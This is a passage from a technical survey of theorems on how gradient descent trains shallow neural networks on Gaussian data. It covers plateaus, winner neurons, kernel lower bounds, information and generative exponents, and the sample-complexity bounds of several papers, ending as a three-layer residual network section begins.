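dvᵢ/dt = c aᵢ v̂ᵢ² vᵢ,

with a positive constant c. The length of a typical neuron is still of order one, so this is roughly the equation dv/dt = τv³ with τ = c aᵢ. Its solution is

v(t)² = 1 / (1/v(0)² − 2τt),

which goes to infinity at time 1/(2τv(0)²). Here τ is about 1/d and the largest starting values of v(0)² are about (log d)/d, so nothing visible happens until a time of order d²/log d. This is the long plateau in the loss.

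The solution also magnifies a head start, since a squared coordinate that starts at 2s goes to infinity by the time one that starts at s has doubled. In the real dynamics, v̂ᵢ² cannot exceed 1, so nothing becomes infinite, and the growth becomes exponential once the neuron points mostly along one axis. *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2021) explains the connection with the tensor power method, a standard algorithm that repeatedly applies the target tensor to a random vector. In both cases, the vector turns towards the axis with the largest value of aᵢv̂ᵢ².

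Li and colleagues choose the length of stage 1 so that the threshold on the starting value of vᵢ² is of order (log d)/d. A neuron is a winner if exactly one of its coordinates starts above its threshold. That coordinate becomes polynomially large, and the others remain small. A neuron with two coordinates above their thresholds could end up between two axes, but such neurons are much rarer because they require two unlikely events.

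Among d Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/d, the largest square is typically about 2(log d)/d, so with a threshold lower than this, most neurons would have several growing coordinates. A higher threshold requires a wider network. The square of a given coordinate exceeds C(log d)/d in only a fraction of about d^(−C/2) of the neurons, so the network needs at least d^(C/2) neurons to contain a winner for each direction.

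### What truncation is for

Winners for different directions emerge at different times. Without a cap, the earliest ones would grow to make up a substantial part of the output, which would change the gradient for all the other neurons while some directions still had no winner.

The cap 1/λ₀ prevents this. A winner can still grow to polynomial length, but winners are such a small fraction of the network that even at the cap they add only an inverse polynomial amount to any average. Every direction can therefore acquire its winners while the average behaviour of the other neurons hardly changes. Stage 2 raises the cap so that the winners can grow enough to fit the target, and in the infinite-width analysis no neuron reaches this higher cap.

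### How the winners take over

To follow stage 2, split the second moment E wᵢ² into a part γᵢ from the winners for direction i and a part βᵢ from the neurons that never became large. Ignoring small errors, they change as

dγᵢ/dt = [−Δ + C₁(aᵢ − βᵢ − γᵢ) + C₂(aᵢ − γᵢ)] γᵢ,

dβᵢ/dt = [−Δ + C₁(aᵢ − βᵢ − γᵢ)] βᵢ.

Here Δ is proportional to the error in the total squared length, and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The terms that both equations share come from orders 0 and 2 and keep βᵢ + γᵢ near aᵢ. The additional term for the winners comes from order 4 and above. It is positive while γᵢ is below aᵢ, so the winners keep growing and the other neurons shrink.

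The winners start this stage with a polynomially small share of the weight and gain at a rate of about 1/d. After about (d log d)/η steps they carry nearly all the weight, and the loss is below 1/d by a factor of a small power of log d. After that, the leftover part βᵢ shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to βᵢ², so it falls like 1/t instead of exponentially. The loss is at most of order d times the square of the largest remaining error, and d^(1+10Q)/η steps are enough to bring it down to 1/d^(1+Q).

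This argument works only for a limited time, because it requires the squared coordinates of the losing neurons to stay below about d^(−0.9), and the bound on them grows with time. This is one reason Q has to be small.

### From infinitely many neurons to polynomially many

A real network has m neurons sampled at random from the distribution, and its training uses the average loss over N examples instead of the population loss. The resulting error in each neuron's gradient is at most about (1/√m + 1/√N) times a polynomial in 1/λ, where 1/λ is the current cap. Truncation therefore also helps control this error, because without a cap a few very large neurons could dominate the averages.

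These errors could build up over the plateau. We can pair each neuron with a twin that starts from the same weights but moves as it would in the infinite network. If the gap between a neuron and its twin grew exponentially at rate 1/d for time d²/log d, it would increase by a factor of exp(d/log d), and no polynomial width could offset that growth.

Li and colleagues show that the gaps grow by only a polynomial factor. In orders 0 and 2, the interaction between the gaps of different neurons does not increase the average squared gap. In the higher orders, gaps grow much more slowly for neurons spread over many coordinates than for neurons close to an axis. A neuron is close to an axis for only about (d log d)/η steps before it reaches the cap, which is a small part of the plateau. For the final phase, they start a new comparison, with the infinite network's nearly aligned neurons placed exactly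 on the axes and the few neurons between axes set to zero.

Comparing a finite network with an infinite one becomes more difficult as the target loss shrinks. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the infinite network contains neurons that start closer to a true direction than any neuron in a finite sample, and that these move faster than their finite counterparts. A proof based on this comparison may therefore require a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the inverse of the target loss. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping when the loss reaches a fixed power of 1/d.

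### The lower bound for kernel methods

The matching theorem covers a fixed feature map with polynomially many features, or any kernel with polynomially many training examples. In both cases, some target in the family, with weights between 1/(2d) and 2/d, leaves a population loss of at least order 1/d. For the kernel method, this holds with probability at least 0.999 over the training set, whatever the coefficients.

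The proof adapts an argument of Allen-Zhu and Li. It builds a large collection of targets that differ in a part no small set of features can cover:

1. Choose a constant r that is a power of 2, and divide the d coordinates into d/r blocks of r coordinates each. There are at least d^(Ω(r)) ways to do this such that no two divisions share a block.
2. Within each block, take as directions the r columns of a Hadamard matrix. This is a matrix with entries ±1/√r whose columns are orthonormal. The columns from all the blocks together form an orthonormal set of d directions.
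3. Write each input coordinate as a size times a random sign. For Gaussian inputs, the signs are independent of the sizes, so one can fix the sizes and treat the target as a function of d random signs.
4. Expand that function in products of signs. Each neuron involves only the coordinates in its own block, so a product of r different signs can appear only if those r coordinates form a block.
5. Show that the squared coefficients of these block products typically add up to at least a constant divided by d.

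Different divisions have different blocks, and different products of signs are orthogonal, so the counting argument for fixed features applies. A predictor with a loss well below 1/d would have to capture most of the block products for its target, and doing this for a substantial share of the divisions takes d^(Ω(r)) features. Since r can be any constant, choosing it large enough makes the number of features exceed any given polynomial in d.

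However, the bound weakens as r grows, because the constant in step 5 is r^(−O(r)), which falls very quickly. The theorem therefore gives a kernel loss of order 1/d for every fixed polynomial budget, but the constant is smaller for larger budgets.

### The case of equal weights

When every aⱼ equals 1/d, as in the earlier Hermite example, the best constant predictor has a loss of 0.363/d and the best quadratic has a loss of 0.045/d. In 1,000 dimensions the label is nearly constant, with a mean of 0.798 and a standard deviation of about 0.019.

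The best quadratic predictor is

√(2/π) + (‖x‖² − d) / (√(2π) d).

It uses only the length of x, and its typical error in 1,000 dimensions is 0.007.

An infinitely wide learner with absolute-value neurons would begin training at almost exactly the loss of this quadratic, because its random starting weights already satisfy the conditions for orders 0 and 2 and its output depends only on the length of x. It would therefore start at the plateau, whereas a ReLU learner first has to double the squared lengths of its weight vectors.

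With more data, a fixed kernel can do somewhat better than the quadratic. Ghorbani and colleagues proved their staircase result for inputs on a sphere. If it carries over to Gaussian inputs, a kernel that depends only on inner products would reach a loss of about 0.019/d with somewhat more than d⁴ examples, and about 0.011/d with somewhat more than d⁶. The constant falls with each step, but the loss remains of order 1/d when the number of examples is any fixed power of d.

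### How strong the guarantee is

The bound on the network's error, relative to the label's variance, is of order d^(−Q), which tends to zero very slowly. Since Q is below 1/100, d^(−Q) is still above 0.87 when d is one million. With Q equal to 0.01, it would fall to one half only at d = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the unspecified constant in the bound were 1, the bound would drop below the quadratic predictor's loss only when d exceeded about 10¹³⁴.

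The theorem shows that the losses shrink at different rates, but it does not guarantee an advantage at any practical dimension. The slow rate probably comes from the proof rather than from gradient descent, since the higher-order losses in the paper's simulations fall to small values in only 30 dimensions.

The width and the number of examples that the theorem requires are also hard to assess, because Li and colleagues do not specify the degrees of the polynomials for them, and some of these degrees depend on κ. A rough calculation shows how quickly these degrees can grow. After the network fits orders 0 and 2, vᵢ² is about aᵢd times its starting value, so a winner needs a starting value proportional to 1/aᵢ². If κ = 2, the weights can differ by a factor of 4 and the thresholds by a factor of 16. The strongest direction needs a threshold of about 2(log d)/d, so the weakest needs about 32(log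 d)/d. Only about d^(−16) of the neurons start above that level, so the network needs about d¹⁶ neurons. With d = 100 that is 10³², and the bound in the proof is much worse, because its exponent is doubly exponential in a power of κ.

Ge, Ren and colleagues attribute this dependence to truncation, which holds back every direction until the slowest one catches up. Their work on order-4 tensors avoids truncation. It uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, but adds a small penalty on the weights and repeatedly resets all components that have stayed small. This modified flow learns the tensor's components one after another, from largest to smallest, and their weights can be very different. The theorem is about fitting a known tensor, so it does not by itself cover a network that learns from examples.

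### What each assumption does in the proof

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | The loss splits into separate orders. In the kernel bound, the signs of the coordinates are independent of their sizes. |
| Orthonormal directions | The true directions become coordinate axes, which the sign-flip symmetry and the growth equation for a single coordinate both require. |
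| As many directions as dimensions | Every coordinate has a weight of order 1/d to fit, so there are no irrelevant directions to suppress. |
| Absolute-value neurons in the target | The target has no part of order 1, which would break the symmetry. |
| Positive weights of similar size | The learner has only positive output weights, and every direction has to obtain winners within the same stage. |
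| Labels without noise | The gradient on the training set stays close to the gradient of the population loss. |
| Gaussian starting weights | The neurons begin with the symmetry, and a predictable fraction of them start above each threshold. |
| Output weights tied to lengths | Neurons grow in proportion to their size, so early advantages multiply. |
| Truncation | Early winners do not disturb the others, and a finite sample of neurons represents the infinite network. |

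Some of these assumptions matter less than others. Independent label noise would probably only increase the number of examples needed, since it averages out in the gradient. Li and colleagues also describe a way to handle a target made of ordinary ReLUs. Such a target is a linear function plus half of an absolute-value target, so they fit the linear part by regression, subtract it, and train on the remainder. But their proof does not cover gradient descent applied directly to the ReLU target.

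If there are fewer directions than dimensions, the learner also has to find which subspace the target depends on. Zhou and colleagues find an additional phase in this case, in which weight moves out of the irrelevant directions while the network learns order 2.

The orthogonality assumption is much harder to remove. If the directions are not perpendicular, no choice of coordinates makes each of them an axis, so the symmetry argument fails from the start. Li and colleagues leave that case open. Other algorithms can handle it, but they do not train a network in the usual way.

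### An earlier method with a specially designed loss

Ge, Lee and Ma had already given a gradient-based method that learns such targets in polynomial time, though not by minimising the squared loss of a network. They wanted a learner with the same number of neurons as the teacher, and in their experiments SGD on the squared loss got stuck in that setting, even with orthogonal teacher weights and fresh examples at every step.

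They used the tensor formula to find a remedy, which was to keep only the degree-2 and degree-4 parts of the Hermite expansion of the learner's activation. The loss then contains only the terms of orders 2 and 4. SGD on this loss recovered the teacher in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always would. They conjectured that the loss has no bad local minima under mild assumptions, and described the analysis as technically challenging.

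For the proof they designed a different function of the learner's weight vectors b₁, …, b_d. With an orthonormal teacher and the constants left out, it has three parts:

- Σᵢ aᵢ Σⱼ≠ₖ (wᵢ\*·bⱼ)²(wᵢ\*·bₖ)², which is large when two learner neurons overlap with the same teacher direction.
- −μ Σᵢ,ⱼ aᵢ(wᵢ\*·bⱼ)⁴, which draws each learner neuron towards a single teacher direction.
- λ Σⱼ (‖bⱼ‖² − 1)², which keeps the learner's weight vectors close to length one.

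The teacher's directions appear in these formulas, but one can estimate the function without knowing them. Its value is the label times a degree-4 polynomial in x, averaged over examples, plus the length penalty. Without the second part, bad local minima appear once the largest weight is more than twice the smallest.

Ge, Lee and Ma prove that every local minimum of the full function is global and corresponds to the teacher's directions, up to order, sign and a small change of length. SGD therefore gets within distance ε of a global minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, and a simple further step recovers the output weights. The method also works with noisy labels and extends to teacher directions that are linearly independent but not orthogonal.

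This guarantee is in some respects stronger than the one Li and colleagues obtained three years later, since it reaches any accuracy and does not need extra neurons. It also gives a loss far below 1/d on targets for which the kernel bound holds, so the 2017 result and the later lower bound together imply a gap between kernels and some polynomial-time gradient method. Li and colleagues add a proof that the squared loss is enough, provided that the network has many more neurons than the teacher and training includes truncation. Their analysis covers the sum of orders 2 and 4 that the earlier paper left open, but only for such a wide learner, so it does not settle the conjecture about a learner of the teacher's own size.

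## Later theorems for two-layer networks on Gaussian data

The 2020 theorem for orthonormal weights leaves the number of examples as an unspecified polynomial, whose degree grows quickly when the teacher's output weights differ in size. Later papers give explicit exponents, usually for a narrower class of targets. Some keep the orthogonal directions and restrict the activation. Others let the label be a more general function of the input, as long as it depends on only a few directions.

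Many of these theorems are about online SGD, which takes each gradient step on a single new example, so the number of examples equals the number of steps.

### Equal output weights

Ren and Lee (2024), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, study targets of the form

f\*(x) = Σⱼ φ(vⱼ\*·x), with j running from 1 to P.

The P directions are orthonormal, and P can be anywhere between a power of log d and d. The Hermite expansion of φ starts at degree 2, and its next non-zero term has degree L ≥ 3. Up to logarithmic factors, a network with P neurons learns such a target from d·P^(L−1) examples.

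Training has two stages. The first updates only the hidden layer, using online SGD on the correlation loss −f\*(x)f(x), and rescales every weight vector to length one after each step. This loss omits the squared loss's f(x)² term, through which the neurons influence one another, so each neuron moves independently. The second stage fits the output weights by ridge regression.

To see where the bound comes from, we rotate the coordinates so that the true directions are the first P axes. Each squared coordinate of a starting neuron is about 1/d, so the first P coordinates make up only P/d of its squared length. The degree-2 part of φ makes these P coordinates grow at the same exponential rate. After a time of order log(d/P), they make up a constant share of the squared length, but as in the 2020 proof, their relative sizes have hardly changed. The degree-L part then makes the largest coordinate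 outgrow the others. Its square now starts near 1/P instead of 1/d, so this takes a time of about P^(L/2−1) instead of d^(L/2−1).

With d = 1,000, P = 10 and L = 4, the bound d·P^(L−1) is one million. For targets with no degree-2 part, the corresponding bound for online SGD is P·d^(L−1), which is ten billion.

The activation |z| from the 2020 theorem fits these conditions with L = 4 if one subtracts its mean and ignores the kink at zero. Since P may equal d, the equal-weight version of that target can be learned from about d⁴ examples, with a remaining loss of order 1/d relative to the label's variance. This guarantee is far stronger than the 2020 theorem's d^(−Q), although the training procedure is less natural.

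The theorem excludes activations with a linear part, such as the ReLU. It also excludes the pure quadratic, because with equal weights a quadratic target determines only the subspace that the directions span, not the individual directions. The method requires equal weights because otherwise the degree-2 part of the correlation loss would draw every neuron towards the direction with the largest weight.

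### Very unequal output weights

In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) allow the output weights to differ by any power of P. The target is Σⱼ aⱼσ(vⱼ\*·x), where the aⱼ are non-negative and their squares sum to one. The activation σ must be even, and its Hermite expansion must start at some degree k of at least 4. It therefore can't have a degree-2 part, which rules out the ReLU, |z| and the quadratic. The simplest activation allowed is the polynomial h₄.

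The training is closer to ordinary practice here. Online SGD on the squared loss updates everything at once, with no truncation and no separate stages. The output weight of each neuron equals the squared length of its weight vector, and the starting lengths are a small inverse power of d. To learn all P directions, the network needs about P log P neurons and

d^(k−1) · poly(P) / a_min²

examples, where a_min is the smallest output weight. Unlike the 2020 bound, this one is polynomial in the ratio between the largest and smallest weights.

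Small starting weights make this possible. As long as all the neurons are short, the network's output is close to zero and each neuron turns as if it were alone. For σ = h₄, let s be the squared cosine between a neuron and a direction with output weight a. It follows roughly

ds/dt = 8as²,

the equation behind the plateau in the 2020 proof, so it shoots up at about time 1/(8a·s(0)). Only once the neuron points along the direction does its length grow, until its output weight matches a. At that point the squared loss contains almost no error in this direction, so the direction stops attracting other neurons. The correlation loss has no such mechanism, and strong directions would go on attracting neurons after the network had learned them.

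The starting weights also determine which neuron learns which direction. For h₄, the neuron-direction pair with the largest product of output weight and squared cosine emerges first. The second pair is the one with the largest product among the remaining neurons and directions, and so on. The proof has to show that SGD noise doesn't change this order, even though the gaps between the products can be small. This requires a step size well below what a single direction would need.

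The theorem holds only when P is at most a small power of d. Under its stated conditions, if the output weights are equal and the learner has about P neurons, d must exceed roughly P²⁸, which is 10²⁸ for ten directions. The proof therefore explains a mechanism but gives no guarantee at realistic sizes.

### How separate jumps add up to a power law

When the output weights differ, the network learns the directions one after another, and the loss drops suddenly as it learns each one. With many directions, these drops can add up to a loss curve that looks smooth.

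Suppose aⱼ is proportional to j^(−β) with β above 1/2, and every direction has a neuron with the same starting cosine. The network then learns direction j at a time proportional to j^β, which removes a part of the loss proportional to j^(−2β). After p directions, the remaining loss is proportional to

Σ j^(−2β) over j > p, which is about p^(1−2β)/(2β−1).

Since p grows like t^(1/β), the loss falls like t^(−(2β−1)/β).

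For example, take β = 1 and infinitely many directions. The output weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the contributions to the loss to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If the first direction takes one unit of time, direction j takes j units:

| Time | Directions learned | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 4 | 13% |
| 8 | 8 | 7.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 3.7% |

After the first few directions, doubling the training time roughly halves the loss, as the exponent −1 predicts.

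Ren and colleagues prove this for the full network, where neurons do interact. Up to logarithmic factors, a learner with m neurons has a loss of about

m^(1−2β) + (ηt/d^(k/2−1))^(−(2β−1)/β)

after t steps with step size η. The first term is the contribution of the directions for which the learner has no neurons. Measured in examples, the loss falls more slowly. A weaker direction takes longer to emerge and also requires a smaller step size, so the number of examples needed to reach direction j grows like j^(2β). If one chooses the best step size for each total number of examples n, the loss falls like n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)). With β = 1, that means 1/√n instead of 1/n.

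### Quadratic activations

In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025), Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues prove a similar law, but only for the activation z² − 1. Requiring the directions to be orthogonal loses no generality here, because a weighted sum of terms (vⱼ·x)² is a quadratic form xᵀAx, and the eigenvectors of A give orthogonal directions for the same function.

The number of directions P can be any fixed power of d with an exponent below 1, a much wider range than in the theorem for higher degrees. If β is above 1/2, the loss of a learner with m neurons again falls like t^(−(2β−1)/β) until it levels off near m^(1−2β). But t is measured in units of log d instead of d^(k/2−1), because at degree 2 the overlap with a direction grows exponentially from the start.

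At degree 2, the neurons' components along different directions affect each other throughout training, an interaction that is negligible at higher degrees. Ben Arous and colleagues track the matrix of these components, which follows a matrix Riccati equation, a differential equation with a linear and a quadratic term. If one starting matrix is larger than another, meaning that their difference has no negative eigenvalues, it stays larger at all later times. One can therefore bound the random starting matrix above and below by diagonal matrices, for which each direction evolves separately and has an explicit solution.

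With a finite number of examples, their algorithm makes the learner's weight vectors orthonormal after every SGD step, then fits the remaining degrees of freedom on a small fresh sample. If β is above 1/2, about d examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas kernels need d². If β is below 1/2, the weak directions together carry most of the variance and the bound is d·P^(1+β), which is below d² only if P is smaller than d^(1/(1+β)). They conjecture that d·P examples would be enough.

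None of these three theorems covers teachers with activation |z| and very unequal output weights. One requires equal weights, another requires an activation with no degree-2 part, and the third requires one with only a degree-2 part. None covers ReLU teachers either, because ReLU has a linear part.

### The information exponent and the slow start

If the target depends on only one direction u, the main obstacle is finding u, because a random unit weight vector w in d dimensions has an overlap w·u of only about 1/√d.

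The information exponent measures how hard it is to escape this starting point. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defined it as the degree of the first non-zero term in the expansion of the population loss in powers of the overlap. For a Gaussian single-index target, this is the lowest positive degree in the Hermite expansion. It is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for |z| and 4 for h₄.

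Take a single neuron σ(w·x) that has the same activation as the target σ(u·x), and let q = w·u. When q is small, the term of lowest degree k dominates the loss and

dq/dt ≈ c·q^(k−1)

for a positive constant c. If k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant speed from the start. If k = 2, it grows exponentially and takes a time of order log d to become visible. If k is 3 or more, the initial speed is so low that this takes a time of about d^(k/2−1).

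Noise further increases the number of examples needed. Each SGD step also moves q by a random amount of about η, and over T steps these add up to about η√T. This total has to stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d, while the running time ηT has to reach d^(k/2−1). Together, these conditions give a step size of about d^(−k/2) and about d^(k−1) steps.

The theorem confirms this estimate. Slightly more than d examples are enough if k = 1, about d(log d)² if k = 2, and about d^(k−1)(log d)² if k is 3 or more. Except for the logarithms, this form of SGD can't do better. Once the overlap reaches a constant level, about d further examples bring it close to 1. So for k = 4 and d = 1,000, ignoring the logarithms, the search uses around a billion examples and the rest of training only a few thousand.

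For a polynomial of degree p > 1, k is at most p, so online SGD needs fewer examples than the d^p that a kernel method needs. But the theorem covers a single neuron that already has the right activation, whereas a network has to learn the one-dimensional function as well as the direction.

### Polynomials in a few directions

Damian and colleagues handle unknown polynomials of degree p in r directions, on Gaussian inputs and with noisy labels. Their two-layer ReLU network needs about

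d²r + d·r^p

examples, up to logarithms and a factor for how unevenly the target varies in its r directions. It needs a width of only about r^p.

For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, the first term is 2,000,000 and the second is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The network therefore needs about 2 million examples, almost all of them to find the two directions. A kernel needs d^p = 10¹², or 500,000 times as many.

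The algorithm finds them in a single gradient step:

1. Fit a linear function to the labels and subtract it.
2. Start from random hidden weights, with neurons paired so that the network's output is exactly zero.
3. Take one gradient step on the hidden weights, with a learning rate of about √d and just enough weight decay to cancel the starting weights.
4. Draw new random biases, freeze the hidden layer, and train the output weights with weight decay.

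The step works because the expected gradient for a neuron with starting direction w is proportional to Hw plus smaller terms, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. A target that depends on only r directions has no curvature in any other direction, so Hw lies in the span of those r directions for every w. Hw has length about 1/√d, and the smaller terms have length about 1/d. The sampling error in the gradient has length about √(d/n), which falls below 1/√d only when n exceeds d². After the step, the hidden features depend almost entirely on the r relevant directions, so fitting the output layer is an r-dimensional kernel problem.

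Once the network has learned the directions, it can reuse them to learn a second polynomial of degree p in the same directions from about r^p examples, independent of d. Training the output layer on fresh data also reduces the second term in the original bound from d·r^p to r^p.

The condition is that H has rank r. It fails for h₄(u·x), where H is zero. It also fails for z₁² + z₁z₂², where z₁ and z₂ are the two relevant projections of x, because the average second derivatives identify only the z₁ direction. Damian and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is necessary for gradient methods that use only correlations with the label.

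### Closer to ordinary training

*Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) proves that gradient descent can also beat kernels with a constant step size and no separate stages, which is closer to how people train networks than taking one large step and then freezing the hidden layer. The proof covers targets h(u·x), where h is an unknown even polynomial of degree 4 and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The network needs d^3.1 examples and a width of about d^4.05, while kernels that depend only on inner products need at least d⁴/(ln d)⁶ examples.

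The learner averages σ(wᵢ·x) over neurons with weight vectors of length one, where σ is a fixed polynomial of degree 4. The output weights are fixed, so the network can fit h only through the spread of the overlaps wᵢ·u. In the infinite-width limit, the loss depends on two numbers, essentially the averages of (wᵢ·u)² and (wᵢ·u)⁴, and the target determines what each should be. If all neurons had overlaps of the same size, the second average would be the square of the first. Fitting the target requires a larger second average, so training could get stuck with every neuron at the wrong overlap. The proof shows that the overlaps keep enough spread to avoid this.

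As in the 2020 proof, the error from using a finite network could grow exponentially, which here would multiply the number of examples needed by an unknown power of d. Mahankali and colleagues compare the error's growth directly with the growth of the overlaps, which keeps the exponent of d close to 3.

The separation is weaker than it looks from the exponents. With all constants set to one, d⁴/(ln d)⁶ exceeds d^3.1 only when d is above about 500 million, because the logarithm is raised to such a large power. The guaranteed error shrinks only like 1/(log log d)². The target also has a degree-2 part, so the single-step method would need only about d² examples to learn the same function on Gaussian inputs.

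*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) comes closest to standard practice. Minibatch SGD on the logistic loss trains both layers of a ReLU network together, with small random starting weights and a constant step size. The inputs are random signs instead of Gaussians, and the label is the XOR function −x₁x₂. The network learns this function from d examples, up to powers of log d.

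This is the classification task of Wei and colleagues, rotated by 45 degrees. They could train a network on it in polynomially many iterations only at infinite width. The products xᵢxⱼ are also orthogonal functions, so the counting argument applies to every kernel. With d = 1,000 there are 499,500 pairs, and a kernel needs about 250,000 examples to halve the squared error averaged over them.

Early in training the network's output is almost zero, so the neurons evolve nearly independently, as in the theorems with small starting weights. Up to sign, a neuron with a positive output weight should align with x₁ − x₂, and one with a negative output weight should align with x₁ + x₂. For many neurons, the component along the right direction grows exponentially.

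In the second phase the neurons interact. Neurons with a large useful component acquire large output weights. These increase the gradient on the neurons' hidden weights, which makes the output weights grow further, so a small fraction of the neurons can come to produce most of the output. Most proofs avoid the complication of training both layers at once, but here it helps the useful components outgrow the useless ones. If only the hidden layer trained and all output weights had the same size, the useless components could grow about as fast as the useful ones.

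### Reusing data and the generative exponent

The information exponent describes a target under a particular training method. Ren and Lee report that later work made learning substantially more efficient, either by applying a function to the labels before training or by using the same batch more than once.

For example, let the label be y = h₄(u·x), which has information exponent 4. The label is uncorrelated with (u·x)², but y² is large when |u·x| is large, and the degree-2 Hermite coefficient of y² is 4√2, or about 5.7. Squaring the labels therefore lowers the information exponent from 4 to 2. For a single neuron trained by online SGD with a suitable activation, this reduces the number of examples needed from about d³ to about d, up to logarithms.

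Training can have the same effect without anyone transforming the labels. Suppose SGD on the correlation loss takes a step on an example (x, y). The weight vector changes by ηyσ′(w·x)x, so the neuron's input on that same example changes by

η y σ′(w·x) ‖x‖².

Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size near 1/d makes this change of order one. The next gradient on the same example is the label y times a function of the neuron's input, which now also depends on y, so the gradient contains terms in y² and higher powers. These terms don't appear on a fresh example, because the neuron's input doesn't depend on the new label.

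The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label (with finite mean square) can achieve. For every polynomial of fixed degree it is at most 2, and raising the label to a power is enough to achieve this. For h₄ it is exactly 2, because h₄ is even, so any function of the label is also even and has no degree-1 part.

When the target depends on several directions, the exponent is defined in rounds. Each round takes the directions known so far and finds the lowest degree at which some function of the label and the known projections correlates with a polynomial in the unknown projections. The directions this reveals are added to the known set before the next round. The exponent for the whole target is the highest degree needed in any round, and for polynomial targets it is again at most 2.

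### Generic multi-index models with about d examples

By 2024, researchers had proved that a network can learn polynomials in one direction from about d examples by reusing data. A theorem from November 2025, in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), extends this to polynomials of fixed degree in a fixed number of directions. A two-layer network learns them from d^(1+o(1)) examples in d^(2+o(1)) time, with an error that goes to zero as d grows. No algorithm can do much better, since order d examples are necessary and just reading them takes order d² time.

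The method resembles that of Damian and colleagues but takes several steps on the hidden layer instead of one. The activation is flat at zero, with σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) = 1, and the starting weights are tiny. The network's output then stays near zero during the first stage, and with suitable weight decay each step multiplies every weight vector, up to scale, by the matrix

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(0, yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

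Here ℓ′(0, y) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, evaluated at a prediction of zero. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix is called the power method, and it turns the vector towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

With unlimited data, M would have r non-zero eigenvalues, the largest scaled to 1 and the smallest equal to 1/κ, and their eigenvectors would span the relevant subspace. With n examples, sampling noise gives the other d − r directions eigenvalues of up to about √(d/n). A starting vector has about 1/√d of its length in each relevant direction. After T steps, the weakest relevant component is about κ^(−T)/√d and the noise is about (d/n)^(T/2), so the component is at least as large as the noise if n is at least κ²d^(1+1/T). With T = 1, n must grow as d², as in the single-step method, and more steps bring the exponent of d closer to 1.

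But too many steps align every neuron with the strongest direction, and the network loses the others. Avoiding this requires a further T²κ^(2T)·d log d examples. For d = 1,000 and κ = 2, with constants set to one, the total is about 4.0 million examples for one step, 570,000 for two and 4.0 million for three. As d grows, the best number of steps grows like √(log d). The resulting bound exceeds d by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d but faster than any power of log d.

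After the first stage, the algorithm draws new biases and trains the output layer on a second dataset. The first stage reuses the same examples at every step, but here the loss function transforms the labels. With the squared loss, ℓ′(0, y) is proportional to y and M estimates the average second derivatives, so the condition on the target is the same as in the 2022 theorem. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so ℓ′(0, y) is a clipped version of the label. This clipping is enough for the algorithm to learn h₄(z₁) + h₄(z₂), whose average second derivatives are zero.

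The main restriction is that a single transformation, determined by the loss, has to reveal all r directions at degree 2. For any loss, one can construct a target that violates this condition. Zhang and colleagues expect some common loss to work for most targets, but a user who doesn't know the target may have to try several losses. The theorem doesn't cover targets that reveal some directions only after the learner knows others, and it remains open whether a network can learn those targets as efficiently.

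### The results side by side

| Result | Target | Algorithm | Examples, up to constants and logarithms | Departures from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Lee | P orthogonal directions, equal weights, degree 2 plus degrees L and above | Online SGD, then ridge regression | d·P^(L−1) | Correlation loss, separate stages for the two layers |
| Ren and colleagues | P orthogonal directions, unequal weights, even activation starting at degree k ≥ 4 | Online SGD on the squared loss | d^(k−1)·poly(P)/a_min² | Output weights tied to lengths, tiny starting weights |
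| Ben Arous and colleagues (2025) | Quadratic activation, weights j^(−β) | Online SGD, then a separate fit | d if β > 1/2, d·P^(1+β) if β < 1/2 | Weight vectors forced to be orthonormal |
| Ben Arous and colleagues (2020) | One neuron with information exponent k ≥ 3 | Online SGD | d^(k−1) | A single neuron with the right activation |
| Damian and colleagues | Degree-p polynomial in r directions, second derivatives of full rank | One step on the hidden layer, then output training | d²r + d·r^p | Linear part removed, one very large step, hidden layer then frozen |
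| Mahankali and colleagues | Even degree-4 polynomial in one direction, inputs on a sphere | Gradient descent on the squared loss | d^3.1 | Fixed output weights, weight vectors kept at length one |
| Glasgow | XOR of two coordinates, random-sign inputs | Minibatch SGD on both layers | d | Essentially none |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial in r directions, all visible at degree 2 through the loss | About √(log d) steps on the hidden layer, then output training | d^(1+o(1)) | Separate stages, early stopping, loss chosen to suit the target |

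## A three-layer residual network trained all at once

The two-layer theorems so far need Gaussian inputs or inputs nearly as regular, and many of them train the two layers separately. A network with a second hidden layer can build a complicated function from simpler ones that its first hidden layer has learned. Three papers from 2018 to 2020 prove that gradient-based training can use this ability when it trains several hidden layers at once. The results in the first two hold for any input distribution.

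### Keeping the quadratic term

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, train a wide three-layer ReLU network and prove that it does almost as well as the best network in a class of smaller networks with smooth activations. The simplest targets in the class are sums of terms Φ(Σⱼ vⱼφⱼ(wⱼ·x)), where Φ and the φⱼ are smooth functions such as polynomials or sines. The inputs can have any distribution over vectors of length one. The number of training examples needed grows polynomially with a measure of the target's complexity and hardly depends on the trained network's width.

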